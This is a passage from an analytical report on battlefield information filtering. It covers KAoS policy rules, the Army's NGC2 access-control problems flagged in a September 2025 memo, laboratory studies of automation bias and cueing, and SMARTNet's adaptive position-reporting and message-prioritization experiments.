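Writing the rules in plain English did not make their effects easy to predict either. One published rule requires an intelligence officer's approval before US forces send tracking data to UK forces, except for data about signals intelligence units. On its own, this rule exempts some of the most secret units from the check, which makes sense only if another rule forbids sending their positions at all. KAoS warned administrators when two rules might conflict and let specific rules override general ones, but an officer reading a single rule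 could still misjudge what the software would do.

The middleware enforced the rules without relying on the applications or notifying them. This is good for security, because a badly written map program cannot bypass the rules, but it also means that the program cannot warn its user that something is missing. Programs could query KAoS to find out what the current rules allowed them to do, but this helps a sender more than a recipient who does not know that a report exists.

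KAoS also let both administrators and users influence which data went first on a crowded network. Higher-level administrators set general priorities, and users could request priority for what they needed at the time. Bunch and colleagues say that giving some data priority on a limited network amounts to deciding what people will consider and what they will ignore. They do not explain whose choice applies when an administrator and a user disagree.

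### Permission and relevance

KAoS mostly dealt with whether a recipient was allowed to have an information object. A relevance filter such as DSPro assesses whether the object is worth sending. Either can keep a report from a soldier, who cannot tell which one blocked it.

Permission rules and relevance rules should respond to different things. A soldier's clearance does not change when the radio link slows down, but the relevance threshold probably should. A permission error can expose a secret or block a report, and lowering the relevance threshold will not release a blocked report. The software can safely list objects filtered out as irrelevant so that the recipient can request them later. Listing forbidden objects is riskier, because even a title may give away a secret.

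Relevance and permission overlap in rules like the five-kilometre one. The American position is more relevant to the British unit when the unit is nearby, so the rule lets the unit see it. Bunch and colleagues allowed this because if a special operations team unexpectedly comes close to another group, keeping its position secret may get someone killed by friendly fire.

The Army wants NGC2 to use attribute-based access control, in which software compares the labels on each data object with facts about the user, such as clearance, unit and role. At a meeting in October 2025, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's senior signals officer, still described this as a goal and asked how to tag and label data so that its protection moves with it, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Access therefore still depends on how the originator labels the data.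 One wrong label can make the software withhold a report from someone cleared for it, or score it as irrelevant to someone who needs it.

### The September 2025 memo

The best-documented failure of control in NGC2 concerned access permissions. In a memo signed on September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote of the prototype that Anduril, Palantir and others were building, "We cannot control who sees what." Chiulli added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

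According to the findings reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws still to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably get in and stay in unnoticed, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

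Chiulli also criticised what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", in a passage Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril had won the contract in July and had a prototype working in a field test about eight weeks later.

Anduril, Palantir and the Army responded to different parts of the memo. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform, a statement that does not address the complaints about access and logging. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. In early October, he told Stone that the developers had fixed many problems within days or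 weeks and that only one application still had vulnerabilities.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most informative answer. He said that the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but that were "not part of that initial prototype", and accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith. If so, the repair was quick because the controls already existed. But his account also confirms that the memo was right about the prototype at the time, when, for a few weeks, a default setting determined who could see classified information.

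The Army continued its work and began its first field exercise with the prototype on September 15 as planned, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. *Accelerating Transformation* (Marino, 2026) reports that in mid-October an Army panel still listed control of access to data among the concerns it was working on. By August 2026, officials said that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. Public evidence for the repairs comes mainly from the Army and the companies that made them. It is enough to believe that much has improved, but it does not include a retest of each finding.

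Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal objected to the memo itself, telling Washington Technology that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that the right people should have talked instead. A conversation might well have been faster, but it would have left no record, and the public would not know that any user could read everything. Chiulli's career does not seem to have suffered, as the Army later listed Chiulli as acting chief information officer.

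Fixing the access controls did not give soldiers a relevance filter. A system can pass every check in Chiulli's memo and still leave an important report hidden among irrelevant ones. Four months after the memo, the 25th Division, which was using a separate prototype, could take everything from Palantir's software but could not choose which parts to receive.

### Control under the 2026 contracts

The Army placed Anduril's work on the common data layer under an existing ten-year agreement, worth up to $20 billion, that lets the Army pick Anduril products as it needs them, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. Palantir, Raft and Striveworks also help to build the layer.

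Other companies control what runs on top of the data layer. The U.S. Army says Anduril in the 4th Division and Lockheed Martin in the 25th work with commanders to adapt "specific applications, algorithms and hardware" to their missions. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* explains that Lockheed Martin now does this on the data layer of Anduril, its former rival. In October the Army gave nine more companies a total of $93.6 million for one year to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

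According to Lawrence, Anduril agrees that "no single company should control every element" of the system. The contracts spread the applications among many firms, and Ellis expects units to add and drop them constantly. Dropping the data layer would be much harder, because every application depends on it. Military Times describes Lattice as proprietary, so the Army may have to ask Anduril for some changes that it could otherwise make itself or hire a competitor to make.

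The Army has ways to push back. Each of NGC2's four layers has its own Army program manager, and officials told GAO that using several vendors lets them revisit their choices. They were describing the period when Anduril and Lockheed Martin were building rival data layers, so this applies less well to the data layer now. Congress can also apply pressure. In December 2025 it was considering a bill that would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army proved that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

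The budget suggests that selection gets less official attention than transmission. For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2, including $1.7 billion for transport and $140 million, or 4%, for the data layer. These shares don't measure importance, since radios cost more than software, and the data layer determines much of what the rest of the system carries.

Security reviews also cover only part of the problem. They can reveal that an application leaks data, but a secure application can still leave out information a soldier needs. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers at the July test in the Mojave found some applications did not show all the data they needed. Those applications had presumably passed the Army's reviews.

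The Army and Anduril have not said in their contract announcements who may change the labels, the default subscriptions or the models that sort the data. They also have not said whether a unit must approve a change, or be told about it, before it takes effect. If notice is not required, a division could fight with different rules from the ones it trained with and find out only when a familiar kind of report stopped arriving.

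### Does central filtering help or hurt junior commanders?

Under the US Army's doctrine of mission command, a senior commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets junior commanders decide how to achieve it. Officers and scholars disagree about whether a headquarters supports or undermines this doctrine when it filters the information junior commanders receive.

Matei and Reed argue for central filtering on the grounds that mission command has always depended on an unequal flow of information, with more going up than coming down. In the Army's planning process, staff already study a mass of material and then issue an order that contains only the essential tasks. A platoon leader under fire has no time to repeat their work, and beyond a certain point, more information makes decisions worse. If software does the sifting, the platoon leader gets a clear picture sooner and has more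 time to decide. On this view, the filter protects junior leaders' freedom to act, because someone overloaded with reports will wait for instructions.

The opposing case starts from the premise that mission command exists because plans fail. Suppose a convoy has orders to cross a bridge and deliver ammunition before an attack at noon. The headquarters' filter sends it reports about the bridge and the road but withholds every report about other crossings. When the convoy finds the bridge destroyed, its commander knows the purpose of the mission and has the authority to choose another route, but has to call headquarters to ask about the other crossings. Mission command was meant to avoid that dependence on headquarters.

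Army doctrine also requires "mutual trust and shared understanding". Junior commanders who act without orders have to guess what their neighbours will do, which is easier if they have seen the same facts. Self-synchronization rested on the same idea. Uneven information can also shift power upwards. Matei and Reed admit that senior officers who can see everything may start to direct every small decision. They also cite a warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine shows and stop looking for what it leaves out. If people trust the software too much, it could in practice command them.

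Both sides have a point, but the evidence for central filtering is weaker than it looks. Research on overload supports giving junior commanders less information, but it does not show that a headquarters should choose what they get, because junior commanders can also receive less by setting a high threshold on their own filters. Matei and Reed themselves note that current programmes do not treat unequal information as a goal with measurable benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how much of it helps.

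A shared data layer could settle much of the dispute. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Division says the division's layer is "accessible from all Echelons". If so, headquarters can send the convoy a short selection, and the commander can search the layer for other crossings when the bridge is down.

This works only while the convoy has a link. Once jamming cuts it off, the convoy commander has only what the software copied to the vehicles beforehand, so who chooses those copies matters most. At one megabit per second, an hour of copying before departure transfers 450 megabytes. If headquarters chose half and the convoy commander chose the other half, each could pick 45 five-megabyte photographs. The commander might choose a few photographs of bridges that the plan does not use.

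## Do people understand a battle better when a machine selects what they see?

Selecting information for people is worthwhile only if it helps them do better. Experiments show more clearly that it speeds up their responses than that it improves their understanding. People usually respond faster to something that software highlights or selects, but they are also more likely to miss what the software left out, even when it is in plain view.

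The results are easy to misread because researchers measured different things. Most timed people's responses or counted the targets people found, and few tested situational awareness directly.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

An air-defence display can show so many aircraft that a dangerous one is hard to spot. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), St John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded simulated airspace and take defensive action against serious threats. Software continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

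The users responded to threatening aircraft 25% faster with dimming than with an ordinary display. The benefit was greatest for threats away from the centre of the screen, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed version.

The users spot-checked the software's ratings, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be serious threats. The software therefore helped them reach much the same conclusions sooner, but did not improve those conclusions. They could also check a dimmed aircraft at a glance, because it was still on the screen. If DSPro had scored the same aircraft below the threshold, its track would never have reached the user's device.

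### More relevant information without faster decisions

A simulated manhunt suggests that people can't use every relevant report, so a filter may have to do more than remove irrelevant ones. Twenty-four civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory moved four units around a map to capture targets. They received one, five or nine reports of each target's location, all of them relevant. Each report had only a 50% chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square.

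Several reports together could pinpoint a target. If one report placed it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8, the only square next to both. A computer program that made perfect use of the combined reports captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, though the increase from five to nine helped less. People took an average of 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were not statistically significant.

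The program's results show that the extra reports were valuable, but people working under time pressure did not benefit from them. The formal value of information assumes that the recipient makes the best possible decision with each message, so even a filter that applied the formula exactly would overestimate the value of a fifth report to someone already busy with the next target.

A second experiment used 28 pairs of volunteers from a university. One member of each pair acted as an intelligence officer, reading reports and marking likely positions, while the other acted as an operations officer and moved the units. In some pairs, each person saw only the information for their own role, while in the others both saw everything.

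Seeing everything made no significant difference to how fast the pairs captured targets. But people who saw everything rated their own situational awareness lower (3.04 versus 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 versus 3.76). These ratings are opinions, and people who see more may have a better idea of how much they don't know. The experiment comes close to testing a perfect relevance filter, because the experimenters had designed both jobs, knew exactly what each person needed, and withheld nothing important.

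The same experiment tested source labels. Each pair received reports from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds to capture a target when the display labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds when it gave no labels and 17.0 seconds when it swapped the labels, which was significantly worse than giving none. A wrong label could therefore mislead the recipient even if the filter passes the report.

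### Alerts on the Army's tracking map

In *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3*, Barnett and Ross (2008) tested awareness more directly, using a simulation of FBCB2, the map display that US Army vehicles then used to show friendly units and reported enemy positions. People can watch such a map closely and still miss changes. According to earlier research the paper cites, they tend to notice when an icon appears, disappears or changes colour, but often miss a small movement or a change in the icon's type.

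The researchers added automatic alerts for events such as a unit approaching a minefield or crossing a boundary. Participants watched the map for 15 minutes with alerts and 15 minutes without. Every five minutes the screen went blank, and they answered questions from memory about what had been on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

In the first experiment, with six soldiers and 12 students, alerts improved the students' awareness but not the soldiers'. The researchers then made the task harder, added pictures to the alerts and tested 11 other soldiers and 15 other students. The students' improvement did not reappear. Participants averaged 55.23 on the awareness test with alerts and 56.54 without. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three, so the alerts probably did not improve awareness much.

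The work felt easier with alerts. Participants rated their workload at 50.28 out of 100 with them and 54.97 without, a small but statistically significant difference. Barnett and Ross suggest that people felt less responsible for spotting dangerous events because they could rely on the software to do it.

A vehicle commander who spends less effort on the map can spend more on the radio or the view outside, but may also stop looking at the map closely and miss something that triggers no alert. Participants had nothing to do except watch the map, so the experiment could not show which would happen.

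The researchers had expected alerts to distract people at the busiest times. In the last five minutes of the harder version, 36 events each triggered a five-second alert, so an alert was on the screen up to 60% of the time. Even then, alerts did not significantly reduce awareness.

### Cues that depend on where people look

Newer systems can limit their alerts to things people have overlooked. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one with 25 students, most of whom had military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using three wall screens, a tabletop display and nine drones. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze. If the student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, a message appeared or part of the screen flashed.

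Each student did one mission with these cues and one without. Half of the 100-point score was for the convoy's remaining health, and the rest was for speed and for reporting late air strikes. The cues raised scores overall, but the effect depended on the order. Students who began without the cues did much better on their second mission, when they had them, while those who began with the cues did about equally well on both.

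Practice could explain this. Suppose that practice adds P points to the second mission and the cues add C points. The mission with cues should then score C + P points higher for students who got the cues second, and C − P points higher for those who got them first. The difference for the cues-first group was close to zero, so C would be about equal to P, and the cues would be worth roughly as much as one practice mission. Another explanation, offered by Jei and colleagues, is that people use the cues better once they know the task. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

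When the students returned from another task to a complex decision, they typically took 7 seconds to act with the cues and 11 without, but the times varied so much that the difference could be chance. Faster decisions after an interruption may therefore not explain the better scores. In interviews, 88% of students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but it also makes it harder to explain how the cues helped.

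A flashing box doesn't help someone who is looking at a different screen, so Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026) added a beep and a spoken message. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* compares this combination with visual cues alone in a test of 35 cadets and student veterans, who scored significantly higher with sound. Everyone had cues in both missions, so the experiment shows the advantage of adding sound but not the total effect of the system.

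In the eye-movement recordings, students who looked back at the same places a moderate amount did best, while those who did so rarely or very often did worse. A cue might help someone who has stopped looking around, but too many cues could disrupt a sensible routine.

Some evidence also favours highlighting less. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and colleagues in which people looked for important details in military intelligence scenes. One aid marked every person and vehicle, while another marked only the most relevant things, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the important details better with the selective aid. This supports selection when the software chooses well, but leaves open whether people notice the details it fails to mark.

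### The missed nuclear device

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested this question with 16 people, half of them military. In a room with images of hilly terrain on its walls, they wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display and searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier.

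In one trial out of ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which no arrow pointed to. The researchers made the device stand out from the background more than the other targets did, and always placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. They had told participants that finding it took priority over everything else.

People found the device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier and there was no arrow, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank and an arrow was pointing at something other than the device.

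The arrows were always correct and helped people find cued mines much faster than uncued ones, so the harm came from cues that worked as intended. Making the filter more accurate about what it selects would therefore not solve this problem.

The trials may have exaggerated the effect because each one ended as soon as the participant reported something. A person who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no chance to find the device afterwards. No arrow pointed to the soldiers, so they took longer to find, which gave people more time to come across the device while searching. A real scout could report the tank and keep looking, but might see no reason to after finding what the display pointed to.

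The type of display also matters. People found the device somewhat more often when the symbols moved with the terrain than when they stayed fixed on the display. In two later experiments, cues again helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This distraction was smallest with a handheld display.

*Enhancing visual search performance* describes three further experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. Cues made searching more efficient in all three, but participants tended to follow incorrect cues blindly. They also seemed to miss more of the high-priority targets that had no cue, though this was only a trend. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that people follow wrong cues than that they overlook uncued targets.

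### When the software says nothing

Automation bias has two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. Omission is the greater concern with a relevance filter, because when the filter wrongly withholds a message, the user sees nothing to question.

In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the gauges and the map. Those with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

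The aid handled 88 of the events correctly, said nothing about six and gave wrong directions for six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 not announced | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with wrong directions | 3.92 followed | Does not apply |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

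The students with the aid performed better overall but missed over 13 times as many of the six unannounced events as those without it. The aid's value depends on how much those events mattered. It added about 11 correct responses when it worked properly and caused about 2.3 extra misses when it failed to announce an event. If each unannounced event were five times as important as an ordinary one, the extra misses would cancel out the gain, even before counting the aid's wrong directions.

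The students made these errors and relied too much on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. They guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. The aid did not make the task feel easier, and students who had it tracked the moving target no better than those without it.

In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice a machine's mistakes. The 96 participants supervised several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

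People tend to catch false alarms more easily than missed threats, which makes sense because a false alarm draws attention to itself. If a display marks a harmless truck as a threat, the operator will probably look at the truck and may discover the error. If it fails to mark a dangerous truck, the operator has to find it without help. Complaints about false alarms may lead designers to raise the threshold for marking threats, which would reduce the errors that operators are good at catching and increase the ones they tend to overlook.

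Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays. To catch the most errors, they should have spent more time on the worst display, which made six times as many errors as the best one. People who use several filters may also check them all equally instead of focusing on the one most likely to be wrong.

### Officer cadets and AI advice

Recent research on military AI has looked more at errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and no real AI was involved.

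In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are low partly because they also count trials where the advice was correct. The researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the advice when it was wrong.

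The cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill does not seem to explain all of it. Training in AI might explain some of the rest, but the experiment did not test its effect. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

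The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they heard that this was still under way. Whether they were told the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Honest test results could therefore help people decide how much to rely on a filter, but exaggerated ones could lead them to trust it too much.

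Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 trials with cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets did five rounds each, and 44% of those rounds included advice, giving about 519). The 516 trials therefore seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so that keeping the answer was not a rejection of the advice.

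The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so it is better evidence about software that recommends a decision than about software that supplies information. A pilot can reject a recommendation, but if the display leaves out a friendly patrol, the pilot has no recommendation to reject and may believe that the decision was entirely their own.

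Research on language models in military work is at an earlier stage. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave a ten-question, open-book test on a technical manual to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and to an offline system that uses a language model to answer questions from the manual. The system matched the analysts' score of eight out of ten and took 7.1 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5.

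The system has its own relevance filter. It finds 20 passages that might answer a question, rescores them, drops any below a threshold and passes at most five to the language model. If the crucial passage came sixth, the model would answer without it. No analyst used the system during the test, which measured how quickly it answers questions but not whether it helps an analyst understand an image. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare analysts working with and without it.

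### Why selection helps in some tests and harms in others

People's understanding depends heavily on whether they can still see what the software did not select. The Navy users could look at a dimmed aircraft, and Skitka's students could look at the gauges. On average, the students caught 3.56 of the six unannounced events and resisted 2.08 of the six wrong directions, which they could do only by looking at the gauges or the map. Without those correct responses, and with the same results on the other 88 events, their score would have fallen from 88.67 to 83.03, slightly below the 83.68 of the students who had no aid. The aided students' whole advantage therefore depended on being able to check.

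A filter that withholds reports removes this protection, so experiments in which everything stayed in view may make military filters look safer than they are. The simulated manhunt was an exception, because some pairs did not receive part of the information, and they were no slower. But the experimenters knew which information each role required, whereas a real filter has to predict it.

Keeping information visible does not ensure that people notice it, since people missed both the nuclear device and Skitka's gauges while they were in view. The Navy users may have checked more because they were experienced, or because watching aircraft was their whole task. The students had to control a joystick while monitoring the gauges, and each look at the gauges took their eyes off the moving target.

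The evidence on reliability is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. But Foroughi's participants were about equally good at detecting failures on all the displays. Even if people do become complacent, better software usually leaves fewer undetected errors. Out of 1,000 decisions, a display that is 95% reliable makes 50 errors and one that is 70% reliable makes 300. If people never checked the better display, all 50 errors would go undetected. The worse display would leave fewer undetected errors only if people caught more than 250 of its 300.

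A high overall reliability score can also hide the errors that matter most. If most reports were irrelevant, a filter could score well by withholding nearly everything. The accuracy figure for MISTec's topics has the same weakness. The important figure for a recipient is the share of needed reports that get through.

A heavier workload makes a filter more necessary but harder to check. Foroughi's participants were worse at detecting failures when they were busy, and people watching the Army's map knew less about the situation when events came faster. A company commander most needs a filter during an attack, when there is least time to consider what it has withheld. Designers can make withheld reports easier to inspect, but the commander still needs time to look at them.

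### From the laboratory to combat

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. Skitka's students missed 41% of the unannounced events, but that figure is a poor estimate of how much a battalion staff would miss of what its filter leaves out. The staff would have more training and more people looking, but also far more information and an enemy trying to hide.

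Laboratory tasks probably understate some dangers. Yeh and colleagues found that people detected expected targets far more reliably than the nuclear device, although the device had priority and stood out more. The device appeared in 10% of trials, so participants soon learned that it might be there. A real surprise could come once a year, or be something nobody has thought to look for, and might be even easier to miss.

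Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Most participants had learned the task within an hour or two, while soldiers can train with the same display for months and discover what it tends to leave out. Most participants also worked alone, while soldiers can ask each other questions. If a map shows an empty valley, a company commander can call the patrol that passed through it that morning.

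In Yeh's experiment, military participants remembered the positions of targets better than civilians did, but were no better at detecting mines. With only eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The Navy study had the most representative participants, 27 experienced users who did a realistic version of a military task, but it tested dimming information rather than withholding it.

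None of these experiments put a working relevance filter between a real staff and its reports. A closer test would give two similar staffs the same simulated battle and withhold the filter's low-scoring reports from one of them. The researchers could pause the battle several times, as Barnett and Ross did, and ask both staffs where the enemy was, what it was doing and what it would do next. The test would need to include a few important reports that the filter wrongly scored as irrelevant. Otherwise the staff with the filter would have less to read without missing anything important, and would probably do better in the test than it would in combat.

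## How can a filter that works as designed still mislead a force?

Filtering software can withhold a warning from a soldier without any fault in its code, because a rule that makes sense for one message or one vehicle can have bad effects across a whole force. Training might keep a soldier from overlooking a warning on the screen, but even a careful soldier can't see a warning that the software never sent.

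### The cost of a miss

A filter that withholds a relevant message can deprive the recipient of the chance to make a decision, such as whether to take the longer road, and the recipient won't know to complain because they never saw the message. An irrelevant message takes up a little radio capacity and a few seconds of someone's attention, but the recipient can see it and complain.

This asymmetry should make a filter generous. Suppose an unneeded message costs 1 point and a miss costs 200. If p is the chance that a message matters, sending it is worthwhile when

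200 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The filter should therefore send many messages that are almost certainly irrelevant.

In its test, DSPro sent each recipient 997 of 3,445 tracks and withheld the other 2,448. The test did not count how many of the withheld tracks mattered. If, hypothetically, 0.5% did, each recipient would have missed about 12. The table shows what might happen if the designers moved the threshold. Only the total of 3,445 and the 997 tracks sent come from the test, and the other figures are hypothetical.

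| Tracks sent | Relevant tracks missed | Extra tracks sent per miss avoided, compared with the row above | Reading time for those tracks, at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 497 | 52 | | |
| 997 | 12 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 1,497 | 5 | 71 | 6 minutes |
| 1,997 | 2 | 167 | 14 minutes |
| 3,445 | 0 | 724 | 1 hour |

Each additional miss takes more reading to avoid than the last, because the tracks with the lowest scores are the least likely to matter. Avoiding an ambush may be worth six minutes of reading, but probably not an hour, since a tired reader could overlook the one track that mattered. A commander needs to know the number of misses to choose sensibly between the rows, but a unit in the field cannot count messages it never received.

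### Two platoons under the same rules

The same filter can also help one unit and harm another. In the 2018 SMARTNet experiment, Lorke and colleagues simulated a company's attack on a town, with three platoons advancing by separate routes. They based the adaptive rules for position reports on suggestions from Australian Army experts.

| Situation | Fixed rules | Adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Every 30 seconds | Every 10 minutes |
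| Moving, no enemy contact | Every 200 metres or 30 seconds, whichever comes first | Every 200 metres |
| Vehicle in contact with the enemy | As above | Every 80 metres |
| Soldier on foot in contact with the enemy | As above | Every 12.5 metres |

The adaptive rules also changed the priority of position reports, but this had no effect in the main runs because there was no other traffic. The researchers measured how far each platoon's members were, on average, from where the rest of the platoon saw them on the map.

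The adaptive rules gave Platoon 1 a more accurate picture in the advance, the assault and the pursuit. They gave Platoon 2 a much more accurate picture in the pursuit, but a less accurate one in the advance and the assault.

Platoon 2's problems began when it stopped. Under the adaptive rules, a vehicle that stopped 199 metres past its last reported position could stay misplaced on the map for ten minutes, compared with 30 seconds under the fixed rules. Its average error over those ten minutes would be 199 metres under the adaptive rules and about 10 metres under the fixed ones. A neighbouring crew would see the vehicle behind its real position, with nothing on the map to indicate the error.

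Platoon 1 had the same rules but reached its starting position much later, so its vehicles spent less time waiting in the wrong place on the map. The difference between the platoons came largely from their arrival times, which few people would think of as a filter setting.

A second problem in the assault was that the adaptive rules made the reported positions of slow vehicles less accurate. At a steady speed, the average error is half the distance travelled between reports. At five kilometres an hour, that is about 6 metres for a soldier and 40 metres for a vehicle under the adaptive rules, compared with 21 metres for both under the fixed ones. The adaptive rules therefore do worse on average once vehicles make up more than about 43% of a slow-moving group. In a pursuit at 40 kilometres an hour, however, having a vehicle report every 80 metres, as the adaptive rules require, cuts its average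 error from 100 metres to 40.

Each rule is reasonable by itself. Parked vehicles don't need to report often, and vehicles usually move faster than people. Lorke and colleagues found the assault problem with a spreadsheet before they ran the simulation, but the spreadsheet had not predicted a similar problem during the advance.

Judd and colleagues suggested making vehicles report as soon as they stop, which would add one message per stop. They also considered having vehicles in contact report every 12.5 metres, as soldiers on foot do. That would help in the assault, but in a pursuit it would multiply each vehicle's reports by more than six and could delay news of the enemy's position. They concluded that designers have to test such rules in a wide range of scenarios, because the harm appears only in some of them.

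### What became of SMARTNet

The project's leader, Greg Judd, said real radios would be "the ultimate test", according to *Upping the IQ of Army communications* (2018), a news article from DST, Australia's defence science agency. *Context-Aware Networking and Cybersecurity for Resilient Networking* (Chan, Graves and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers planned a field trial for October 2020 but cancelled it because of COVID-19. In 2021 the Australian Army announced a commercial product, SitaWare, as its battle management system, Shephard Media reports.

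SMARTNet continued as a research project, and rules that software learned in simulation replaced the ones experts had written. The researchers also adopted a broader score that penalised late or missing messages. *Message Prioritization in Contested and Dynamic Tactical Networks Using Regression Methods* (Gopalan, Shovon and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the penalty is initially 20 points a second for an undelivered call for help and 5 for an undelivered text message. The penalty for an error in a friendly unit's position is 0.1 points per metre.

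Gopalan and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict these penalties and send the messages with the largest predicted penalties first. On moderately and heavily congested networks, both models reduced the total penalty by 3% to 24% compared with a fixed order chosen by military experts. But on an uncongested network of 13 radios, one of the models, a linear regression, incurred more than four times the penalty of the fixed order. It let units travel further before they reported their positions, which saved capacity on congested networks but made the map less accurate on this one, where there was no need to save capacity.

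*SWAR* (Balasoiu, Honhaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated battle that the project built to test communication rules. The simulation measures losses on each side, which are closer to what commanders care about than errors on a map.

### Out-of-date context

A filter can apply its rules correctly and still mislead a force if it relies on an outdated location for a recipient. Network engineers measure how outdated such information is by its age, the time since the sender created the newest update that has arrived. *A Survey of Freshness-Aware Wireless Networking with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some methods that use this age directly and others that convert it into a measure suited to the task.

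The conversion matters because the same delay can be harmless for one unit and serious for another. A ten-minute-old location is still right for a mortar crew in a fixed position, but a convoy moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be almost seven kilometres away by then. If the filter sends the convoy reports from within two kilometres of its last known location, the centre of that circle can be two kilometres out after only three minutes. Software can estimate the convoy's position from its planned route, but this fails if the convoy has left the route.

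The context a filter holds for a unit also tends to be most out of date when it matters most. A unit that runs into an enemy may change its route, lose its radio link to jamming and need new warnings, all within a few minutes. The filter keeps scoring reports for the old route, so reports about the new one get low scores that look no different from correct ones.

A queue can cause the same problem even when the context was right at first. In *Use of Reinforcement Learning for Prioritizing Communications in Contested and Dynamic Environments*, Craggs, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained software to give each SMARTNet message a priority when it joined the queue. By the time the radio could send the message, newer ones had arrived and the situation had changed. On an uncongested network of 13 radios, where messages barely waited, the software's penalty was 72.5% lower than that of a carefully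 tuned set of fixed rules. On a moderately congested network of 40 radios, its penalty was 15 times as high as that of the fixed rules.

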